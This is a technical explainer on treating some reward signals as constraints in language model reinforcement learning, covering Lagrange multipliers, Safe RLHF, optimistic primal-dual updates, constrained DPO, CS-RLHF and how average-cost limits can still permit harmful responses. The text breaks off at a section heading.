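# Constraint projection, shields and multipliers for combining several reward signals in language model training

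## Why treat some rewards as constraints instead of adding them up?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it on language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after those models have learned to predict text. They usually have several scores. One program may check that the code in an answer runs and another may count the answer's words, while separately trained models rate how helpful the answer is and how much harm it could do. Developers commonly multiply each score by a fixed weight and add up the results. An alternative comes from safe reinforcement learning, the study of systems that have to stay within limits while they learn. The developer maximises one score and treats the others as constraints, each of which must reach, or stay below, a threshold chosen beforehand.

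### One training step

During training, a language model is treated as a policy, which is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The model builds each response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual reinforcement learning terms, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is then added to the text.

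A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy samples a response to each, the scorers grade the finished text, and the training program turns the grades into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. The program then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ along the direction

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t,$$

where $T$ is the number of sampled tokens, $p_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$, and $A_t$ is that token's advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely; the size of the advantage sets how hard the update pushes. The formula has room for only one advantage per token. If five scorers graded the response, somebody has to decide how five numbers become one, and the model learns nothing about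 the five beyond what survives in that figure.

Developers often make several updates from the same batch of responses, which saves computation but can make the policy much worse. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a clipping method called PPO. PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict how well a response will score, and computes advantages from the difference between prediction and outcome. It also divides each token's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Once that ratio leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82, while the same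 updates without any limit averaged −0.39.

For a language model the value function is expensive, since it is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and standardises their scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ within the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{d}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - m)^2}.$$

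Here $m$ is the group's mean score and $d$ its standard deviation. Every token of response $i$ receives the advantage $\hat A_i$, and the update uses PPO's clipping. If a model attempts a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO needs many responses per question because it compares each response only with the others in its group. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems.

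Most such training includes one more term. A policy that chases a score can drift into text that the scorer likes and people do not, so developers charge it for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of that movement is the KL divergence. In PPO the charge goes into the reward at each token,

$$r_t = r_\varphi(q, o_{\le t}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})},$$

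where $r_\varphi$ is the score, $q$ the prompt, $o_t$ the token and $\beta$ the price of drifting. GRPO leaves the reward alone and puts the KL penalty directly into the training objective; *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. Some later work drops the penalty altogether, among it *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), where a rule-based checker supplies the reward.

Choosing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ already poses the problem that the rest of this field tries to solve. Schulman and colleagues observed that no single coefficient works well across different tasks, or even throughout one task. They penalised the distance between successive policies rather than the distance from a reference policy, but the difficulty is the same. One remedy they tried was to set a target distance, then halve $\beta$ whenever the policy moved much less than that and double it whenever the policy moved much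 more. On the robot tasks this scored at best 0.74, slightly above the 0.72 of the best fixed coefficient. Its main benefit is that it removes the need to search for $\beta$, since a poor starting value corrects itself within a few updates. Moskovitz and colleagues adjust the penalty for leaving the reference policy in a similar way, so the penalty effectively acts as a constraint.

### Where the scores come from

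Each of the scores is a reward component, and developers obtain them in several ways.

A reward model is a network trained on comparisons in which people, or another AI system, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training fits the network so that the gap between the two scores, $R_1$ and $R_2$, predicts the choice. The usual formula gives the probability of preferring the first response as $\sigma(R_1 - R_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A response that leads by 1.8 points is therefore predicted to be preferred about 86 per cent of the time. Because the formula uses only the gap, adding ten points to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A threshold such as 3.0 therefore has no meaning until someone checks what responses with that score look like.

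A cost model scores harm, so lower scores are better. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one alongside a reward model for helpfulness and had annotators judge the two qualities separately. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators also checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe. Training used these labels to set the boundary at zero, with positive scores meaning unsafe. This gives the cost model a natural threshold, which an ordinary reward model lacks.

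Programmatic rewards come from rules or programs. The standard reward for code is the fraction of unit tests that a program passes, so seven passes out of ten earn 0.7 (Bista, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). For mathematics, the reward is often 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) used format and length as training signals for mathematics without an answer key.

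A judge model is a language model that grades a response for qualities that simple rules can't measure. Bista describes a setup that runs the tests first, then uses a learned judge to assess the answer's style, explanation or safety. For example, a coding assistant might earn one score for working code and another for clearly explaining what it changed.

These components come in different units. One is a fraction, another is a number with no fixed zero, and a third is a word count. Adding them up requires deciding how much of one is worth how much of another.

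### What a weighted sum allows

Suppose a developer adds a helpfulness score and a safety score, each with weight 1, and regards any safety score under 0.5 as a failure. Response A scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a total of 1.2. Response B scores 0.5 and 0.6, a total of 1.1. Training favours A, even though it fails on safety, because the sum doesn't take the 0.5 minimum into account. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that used equal weights in this way, adding scores for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety with a weight of 1 each.

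A safety weight above 1.25 puts B ahead of A, but it also sets the trade-off between helpfulness and safety for every other response. At a weight of 1.5, a response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety totals 1.65 and loses to a near-refusal that scores 0.3 and 1.0, which totals 1.8. Both clear the floor, and the developer would much rather have the first. An unsafe response can also still win if it is helpful enough.

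Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that in some problems no fixed penalty weight gives the right solution. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the solution is $x = \pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87. The penalised version drops the limit and minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$ for a fixed weight $c$. Its minimum is at $\pi/2$ when $c$ is below 1, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit, and at 0 when $c$ is above 1, where $\sin x$ is 0 but $\cos x$ has its worst value, 1. When $c$ is exactly 1, the two ends tie. The penalised function is concave for any positive $c$, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval, while the constrained solution lies between the ends.

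Even when a good penalty weight exists, finding it can take several training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to end up with at least half of its parameters at zero. It took seven complete training runs to find a weight that achieved this, while a method that uses the limit directly can do it in one. They also make a point about accountability, which I think is more important for language models.

 

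A team that adds up weighted rewards can end up accepting a few unsafe responses in return for a little helpfulness without anyone having decided to, because lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning. If safety is a constraint instead, lowering its threshold is a visible change to a stated requirement.

Their claim has limits, most of which they state themselves. It covers only non-negotiable requirements, and they accept weighted sums for preferences. In convex problems, roughly those without bulges like the one above, a weighted sum with the right weight recovers the constrained solution. A constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data. Their experiments cover a toy function, network sparsity and a small classifier. The language model that trades safety for helpfulness is only an illustration.

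### Thresholds in place of weights

The formal version of the alternative is older than language models. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a controller that acts step by step, where each action changes the state and brings a reward. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. His formulation minimises one cost and puts inequality constraints on the others. For a language model, with prompts $x$ and responses $y$, the constrained Markov decision process becomes

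$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r_0(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r_i(x,y)\right] \ge b_i,\quad i = 1,\dots,N.$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward to maximise, $r_1$ to $r_N$ are the constrained components, and $b_i$ is the threshold for component $i$. For a cost, the inequality is reversed. Developers usually keep the KL penalty too. For example, *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) defines the objective as expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, subject to a limit on expected cost.

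If a policy can choose at random between responses A and B, and its average safety score must be at least 0.5, the best policy gives A a quarter of the time and B the rest. Its average safety is exactly 0.5 and its average helpfulness is 0.625. A weighted sum does not single out this policy, because A is always best when the safety weight is below 1.25, B is always best when it is above 1.25, and every mixture ties at 1.25. Adding a KL penalty makes the change from A to B gradual, so some weight will produce an average safety of 0.5, but the developer has to find it. The constraint applies only to the average, however, so a quarter of the responses are still A, which scores below 0.5 on safety.

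The tools that enforce such limits intervene at different places in the training loop, and some of them work after training too.

| Tool | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | The weight on a constrained component | Raises the weight while the policy violates the constraint and lowers it while the policy meets it |
| Projection | The update, or the distribution over responses | Substitutes the nearest one that satisfies the constraint |
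| Safety layer | The action, after the policy proposes it | Changes it to the nearest action that the layer judges safe |
| Shield | The action, before it takes effect | Blocks or replaces an unsafe action |
| Gate | The payout of a reward | Pays one reward only if the response has passed another check |

Where a constraint is applied affects what the model learns. Multipliers and gates change the advantage, so they teach the policy to behave differently. A gate that counts helpfulness only when safety reaches 0.5 would give response A a total of 0.2 and response B a total of 1.1, reversing their order without any new weight. A shield, by contrast, can stop a bad action while leaving the policy just as likely to propose it again. For computer networks, Bista recommends using a reasoning model to suggest how to reroute traffic and a separate safety layer to enforce the hard limits.

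### What independence would require

Much of the appeal of constraints is practical. A developer would like to specify a safety floor, a length limit and a test pass rate separately, and revise any of them without changing the others. Because all the components train one policy, they will always conflict to some degree. A stricter safety floor, for example, may reduce helpfulness. Useful independence is therefore narrower than a complete absence of conflict, and it requires three things.

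The developer must be able to set each threshold independently of the others. For example, a word limit that is sensible alone should remain sensible when a minimum safety score is added. This did not hold in one case of dialogue training, where Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best values for two scores together differed from the best value for each alone.

Tightening one threshold must also change only how strongly that component pulls on the next update. Other multipliers may move later, once the policy's behaviour on their components has changed, but the adjustment itself should not change the pull of those components. GRPO can break this rule if a developer adds the weighted scores first and then standardises the sum. Girgis and colleagues show that changing one multiplier then alters the divisor for every score.

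Finally, meeting a threshold must mean that the property it is meant to measure holds. Each reward component is a proxy for something the developer cares about, and training optimises the proxy. For example, requiring code to pass all its unit tests guarantees correct behaviour only on the cases those tests cover.

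## How can training learn how much weight each constraint needs?

A policy update uses only one advantage per token, so a constraint affects training only after it is converted into a weight. With a multiplier, the developer sets only the limit, and the training program adjusts the weight based on the policy's behaviour.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a policy can respond to a delicate question in three ways. A refusal has zero reward and zero cost. A careful answer has a reward of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1, and a full answer has a reward of 1.0 and a cost of 0.5. The developer wants the highest average reward with an average cost of at most 0.2.

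Careful answers alone cost less than the limit allows, so the policy can also give some full answers. If a fraction $q$ of its answers are full and the rest careful, the average cost is $0.1 + 0.4q$, which reaches the limit of 0.2 at $q = 0.25$. The best policy therefore gives 75 per cent careful answers and 25 per cent full ones, for an average reward of 0.7.

A fixed weight $\lambda$ on the cost gives each answer the score $r - \lambda c$:

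| Weight on cost | Refusal | Careful answer | Full answer | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.75 | Full |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Careful and full tie |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | Careful |
| 7 | 0 | −0.1 | −2.5 | Refusal |

A weight below 1 produces only full answers, a weight between 1 and 6 produces only careful ones, and a weight above 6 produces only refusals. As with responses A and B earlier, no fixed weight uniquely selects the best mixture.

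The standard way to solve the problem starts from the Lagrangian, which combines the reward and the limit $b$ in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - b\right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Take any policy and look for the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ smallest. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and a larger $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without end. If the policy keeps the limit, the smallest value is simply its average reward, which $\lambda = 0$ gives. Choosing the policy whose smallest value is highest is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem. Training uses the opposite order:

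$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ L(\pi, \lambda).$$

The two orders give the same value here because the policy can mix answers freely and some policies stay strictly below the limit. In the example, the inner maximum is $1 - 0.3\lambda$ for $\lambda$ up to 1, then $0.6 + 0.1\lambda$ up to 6, and $0.2\lambda$ after that. It is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals 0.7, the reward of the best mixture that meets the limit. That multiplier is also the rate at which the best average reward rises with the limit, so raising the limit from 0.20 to 0.21 would add 0.01 to the average reward.

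Training can't solve either half exactly for a language model, so it alternates small steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c]\right), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}[c] - b\right)\right).$$

Here $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are step sizes. The policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the current weight. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is minus the violation, so the multiplier step lowers $L$ by adding the violation, scaled by its step size, to $\lambda$. The maximum with zero prevents a negative weight, which would reward the policy for harm.

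Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the best policy for a fixed multiplier under the usual KL penalty. With one reward and one cost, it is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, a multiplier of about 1.27 produces 74 per cent careful answers, 25 per cent full ones and a few refusals, with an average cost of 0.2. A fixed weight of 1.27 would give the same result, but a weight of 1 gives an average cost of 0.30, and a weight of 1.5 gives 0.15. The right weight also depends on $\beta$, the reference policy and the scale of each score.

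Some methods use this formula to calculate the multiplier from the reference policy's responses before training the policy. Li and colleagues call these one-shot methods and warn that a large network may be unable to reach the exact distribution in the formula.

### Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, brought learned multipliers to language models. Its annotators were more consistent when they labelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They agreed with one another 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, compared with 61.65 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. Training on the single preference still made the model more helpful, but it improved harmlessness much less than training on the separate labels did.

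The cost model learns from pairs in which annotators marked one response, $y_h$, as more harmful than the other, $y_l$. Each response also has a safety label $s$, which is $+1$ for unsafe and $-1$ for safe. For one pair, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(C(y_h) - C(y_l)\right) - \log\sigma\left(s_h C(y_h)\right) - \log\sigma\left(s_l C(y_l)\right).$$

The first term puts the two responses in order, as in an ordinary reward model. The other two fix the zero point by, in effect, comparing each response with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose score is 0. An unsafe response adds 0.13 to the loss if its score is 2 and 2.13 if its score is −2. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved far less. In their account, the comparisons determine which direction the policy moves in, and the labels allow the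 multiplier to adjust to whether the policy has moved far enough.

The constraint was first written as a limit on every response, then relaxed to a limit on the average across responses because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the stricter version.

The KL penalty needed some care. Safe RLHF charges half of it to the reward and half to the cost, then divides the combined signal by $1+\lambda$. Writing $k$ for the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy, the result is

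$$\frac{\left(r - \tfrac{\beta}{2}k\right) - \lambda\left(c + \tfrac{\beta}{2}k\right)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}k.$$

The weights on reward and cost always add up to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ each gets half, and at $\lambda = 9$ the cost gets 90 per cent. The penalty for leaving the reference policy stays at $\beta/2$ for every $\lambda$. If the whole penalty were part of the reward, dividing by $1+\lambda$ would cut it to a tenth at $\lambda = 9$, just when the cost was affecting the policy most.

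The multiplier update works on the logarithm of $\lambda$:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\left(\bar C_k - b\right),$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of recent costs. This keeps $\lambda$ positive, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and an average cost 2 points above the threshold, one step raises a multiplier of 1 by about 8 per cent and a multiplier of 0.5 by only 4 per cent.

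Dai and colleagues applied the method three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions but often gives harmful answers. In each round they collected comparisons, trained new reward and cost models and ran reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the latest model with prompts and added the successful ones to the training set. The cost threshold in the first round was 0, the boundary between safe and unsafe. In the other two rounds it was −3, which left a margin below that boundary.

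On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score computed from head-to-head results, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the ratings rose by 245 and 268 points, respectively. The whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels, produced these gains, so they don't measure the multiplier's contribution alone.

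A comparison with fixed weights tests the multiplier more directly. Dai and colleagues trained models on $r - \nu c$ with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare each with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

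That last result is stronger than the theory predicts. With a KL penalty and an ideal optimiser, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would give the same policy, so the multiplier should save the developer a search but not beat the best weight the search could find. Perhaps the best fixed weight lay between the values tested, or perhaps changing the weight during training helps the optimiser. The fixed-weight formula also lacks the division by $1+\lambda$, so a large $\nu$ may have weakened the KL penalty relative to the other terms.

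The multiplier also depends on the cost model's zero point. On test data, the cost model put 95.62 per cent of responses on the correct side of zero in the first round, but only 84.54 and 85.88 per cent in the two later rounds.

### Why multipliers oscillate

The three-answer example shows the problem if the policy always switches completely to the highest-scoring answer. The multiplier starts at 0.05, with a step size of 1. The policy gives full answers, which exceed the cost limit by 0.3, so the multiplier climbs to 0.35, 0.65, 0.95 and 1.25. Careful answers now score highest. They are 0.1 under the limit, so the multiplier falls to 1.15, 1.05 and 0.95. The policy then returns to full answers, and the cycle repeats.

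In each cycle, the policy gives careful answers for three steps and full answers for one. Its average over time equals the best mixture, with a cost of 0.2 and a reward of 0.7, but no single version of the policy behaves that way. If training ends on the full-answer step, the developer releases a model whose average cost is 0.5, two and a half times the limit.

A real policy changes more gradually, but the multiplier still lags behind it. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost drops to the threshold, so it peaks just as the policy meets the constraint. The policy then becomes too cautious, and the multiplier takes time to come down.

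Li and colleagues show that ordinary alternation can fail even on a simple problem. In this problem, the policy is a number $x$, the multiplier is a number $y$, both can be negative, and the Lagrangian is $xy$. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both numbers move at the same time with a step size of 0.1, the pair circles the solution, and its distance from it grows by about half a per cent with every step. A pair that starts at distance 1 is at distance 1.64 after 100 steps.

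Many proofs for this kind of training therefore show only that the average of all the versions approaches the solution. To rely on this result, a developer would have to keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each prompt. Averaging the parameters isn't equivalent, because a network's outputs don't change in proportion to its parameters. In practice, developers release the last version, which these proofs don't cover.

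### When no policy meets every threshold

Suppose the example also requires an average helpfulness reward of at least 0.8. The training program maximises a third score, such as brevity, and gives the helpfulness requirement its own multiplier. No policy can meet both this requirement and the cost limit, because the highest average reward within the limit is 0.7.

Full answers are 0.3 above the cost limit and 0.2 above the helpfulness floor. Careful answers are 0.1 below the cost limit and 0.2 below the helpfulness floor. If room to spare counts as a negative violation, the two violations add up to 0.1 for either kind of answer and 0.6 for refusals. The sum of the two multipliers therefore grows by at least 0.1 times the step size at every update, whatever the policy does.

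As the multipliers grow, the brevity score, which training was supposed to maximise, counts for less and less until it no longer affects training. If both multipliers use the same step size, the policy's average behaviour drifts towards 37.5 per cent full answers, with a cost of 0.25 and a reward of 0.75, missing each threshold by 0.05. Nobody chose that compromise, and a different pair of step sizes would produce another one.

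The convergence proofs exclude this case by assuming Slater's condition, meaning that some policy meets every threshold with room to spare. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, consider the assumption reasonable for a single harm limit, because a model that refuses harmful questions would satisfy it. That argument fails if there is also a minimum helpfulness threshold, because refusals don't meet it.

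Du and colleagues also use the condition to cap the multiplier. Suppose a known policy meets the limit with a margin $m$, and its reward is $g$ below the best permitted reward. At the correct multiplier $\lambda$, no policy's Lagrangian can exceed the best permitted reward. The known policy's Lagrangian is its reward plus $\lambda m$, so $\lambda$ can be at most $g/m$. In the original example, refusals have a margin of 0.2 and a reward 0.7 below the best, which gives a bound of 3.5. Careful answers give a bound of 1, which equals the correct multiplier. Their algorithm caps the multiplier at twice a known bound. If the thresholds can't all be met, the cap keeps the multiplier from growing forever, but once the multiplier reaches the cap it is a fixed weight.

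### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues tackle oscillation by predicting where the policy and the multiplier are heading, then using the prediction to correct each update. In their language model experiments, the multiplier responds to

$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

instead of the current violation $g_t$. If the average cost was 0.3 over the limit at the last step and is 0.1 over now, the corrected value is −0.1. The multiplier starts to fall before the policy has reached the limit, which reduces the overshoot.

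In the problem with Lagrangian $xy$, applying this correction to both numbers makes them drift toward the solution instead of away from it. With the same step size of 0.1, a pair that starts at distance 1 from the solution is at distance of about 0.61 after 100 steps.

Their theorem covers the last version of the policy and shows that the distance to the best policy and multiplier shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded scores, a reference policy that gives every response some probability, and exact updates over all possible distributions. For a real network with noisy updates, Li and colleagues prove only that training ends up near the solution, at a distance that depends on the size of the errors. The step sizes they suggest get smaller as the number of constraints and the range of the scores grow, so adding constraints slows the updates.

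The first test of the method used a policy with two actions. The first action had a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second had a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. Average safety had to be at least 0, so the policy could choose the first action at most 30 per cent of the time. Ordinary updates kept oscillating, while optimistic updates settled on the correct policy.

The language model test started from Alpaca-7B and used the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while ordinary updates ended with worse safety. But Li and colleagues chose step sizes to destabilise the ordinary method. Their policy learning rate was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and their multiplier step size was 0.5, where Safe RLHF used at most 0.04. The experiment shows that the correction tolerates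 large steps, but not whether it would benefit a carefully tuned Safe RLHF run. The policy also used standard PPO updates, so the experiment tested only part of the algorithm in the proof.

### Learning the constraint from comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best KL-penalised policy and solves it for the reward:

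$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

The last term cancels when two responses answer the same prompt. The difference between their rewards then depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so training can fit the policy directly to people's choices.

Du and colleagues extend this to a constraint. They first train a model $\pi_r$ for helpfulness with ordinary DPO. They then solve the formula for the cost instead of the reward, which gives the difference in cost between two responses as

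$$c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2) = \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}\right].$$

Fitting this to comparisons of harm lowers the probability of the more harmful response relative to the helpful model. A larger multiplier $\lambda$ requires a larger shift for the same difference in cost. After each round of fitting, the algorithm estimates the new policy's average cost and updates $\lambda$. It trains two models, while Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy. Most of the experiments fit on a single 96-gigabyte GPU.

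In theory, both the lost reward and the violation of the limit shrink as the number of rounds grows, apart from errors in estimating costs and learning from limited data. This guarantee assumes that Slater's condition holds, that a bound on the multiplier is known, and that the comparisons cover the relevant responses. A variant that collects new comparisons during training does not need the last assumption. However, the guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds. In the cycle described earlier, such a draw would pick the full-answer policy one time in four.

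Du and colleagues mostly fixed the multiplier $\lambda$ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Their adaptive version started from the model with $\lambda = 2$, used an existing cost model to measure harm and ran for 20 steps, which took less than an hour on four GPUs. On the Safe RLHF test prompts, their models did better than most DPO-based alternatives but worse than the third-round Safe RLHF model. They report that adapting the multiplier improved performance significantly.

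The reported scores make that claim hard to accept. At the chosen threshold of 1.495, the adaptive version scored −3.05 for harmlessness and −9.96 for helpfulness (higher is better). The version with a fixed $\lambda$ of 3 scored 10.60 and 0.14 with the same evaluation models and test prompts. Raising the threshold to 1.5 changed the adaptive version's scores to −4.54 for harmlessness and −4.26 for helpfulness. Such a small change in the threshold shouldn't matter that much, and 20 steps may be too few for the multiplier to settle.

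### Does a fixed penalty remove the tuning?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the multiplier update altogether. Their method, CS-RLHF, keeps a fixed weight but charges the policy only for the part of its average cost that exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\,\max\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - b,\ 0\right).$$

This penalty improves on an ordinary fixed weight. In the three-answer example with $\lambda = 2$, the best mixture incurs no penalty and scores 0.7, while careful answers alone score 0.6 and full answers alone score 0.4. An ordinary weight of 2 would produce only careful answers, because it also penalizes cost that the limit allows. With the new penalty, any weight above 1 gives the right mixture, and in theory 100 works as well as 2.

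Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the limit. That policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute reward. If $R_{\max}$ is 1 and the allowed excess is 0.01, the theorem requires a weight of 100, although any weight above 1 would be enough in the example. The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the best permitted policy has a non-negative average reward. Doubling the required weight removes the need for that assumption. Despite the method's name, the certificate covers only the average cost.

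The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. The update applies no penalty while the average cost is under the limit and the full penalty as soon as the cost goes over. With a weight of 30, full answers in the example score −14 and careful answers −2.4 whenever the penalty is on, so the update pushes the policy towards refusals. When the penalty is off, the update pushes towards full answers, so the policy can still oscillate even though the multiplier no longer does.

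Human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts and preferred CS-RLHF 54.4 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 59.5 per cent for harmlessness, with ties counted as half. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals, the cost model from CS-RLHF classified 106 of CS-RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model, partly because they found that the old one reacted to alarming words. They did not separate the effects of the new cost model and the new penalty, which they leave to future work, so we can't conclude from these results that a fixed penalty is better than a multiplier.

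Another of their reasons for replacing the cost model is less convincing. They argue that comparisons can outweigh the safety labels in Safe RLHF's loss and push a safe response's score above zero. In their example, five responses produce ten comparisons but only five labels, and a safe response with a score of −0.9, which annotators consider slightly worse than another safe one, ends up at about 0.1. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both responses' safety labels in every comparison, so the labels gain weight along with the comparisons. With those labels included, the same calculation gives −0.45, which is still safe.

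The paper's own evidence contradicts the claim about tuning. Pandit and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trying several values, and they say the right value depends on the task. When they let the weight vary between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. With the weight fixed at 30, every response was in the safe region, but helpfulness dropped considerably because training also suppressed safe answers close to the limit.

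According to the theorem, a weight higher than necessary should not reduce reward. One likely reason for the gap is noise. Training estimates the average cost from a limited batch of responses, and some batches will exceed the limit by chance even when the policy's true average is within it. A larger weight increases the penalty for these batches, which pushes the policy further below the limit than the developer asked for. The developer therefore has to search for a weight high enough to stop jailbreaks without suppressing useful answers.

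## Does a limit on average cost protect individual responses?

Learned multipliers and fixed penalties both respond to the policy's average cost, which can stay within its limit while some responses do serious harm. In the three-answer example, every cost was zero or higher, so a cautious answer could only leave part of the limit unused. The cost model in Safe RLHF, however, gives safe responses negative scores, which can offset the scores of harmful responses in the average.

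### How safe responses offset harmful ones

A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost and still give unsafe responses. Suppose it answers the same prompt four times. Three answers are refusals with a cost of −4 each, and the fourth gives dangerous instructions and has a cost of 6. The average is −1.5, which satisfies a limit of 0. The same thing can happen across prompts, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the response to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, but the second response is unsafe.

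If every safe response costs $-s$ and every harmful one costs $h$, a limit of $b$ on the average permits a harmful share of up to

$$p = \frac{s+b}{s+h}.$$

Suppose each safe response has a cost of $-s = -10$ and each harmful one a cost of $h = 5$. A limit of 0 on the average cost then allows two-thirds of the responses to be harmful. Lowering the limit to −3, as Dai and colleagues did in their later rounds, reduces this share to 47 per cent. But if the policy's safe responses then become even safer, with a cost of −20 instead of −10, the permitted share rises to 68 per cent, although the harmful responses are as bad as before.

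The multiplier adds to the problem because, once the average cost is under the limit, it falls and training shifts towards helpfulness. Peng and colleagues tested this with several sets of prompts, including one on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. At the end of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under Peng and colleagues' method.

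### A limit on every response

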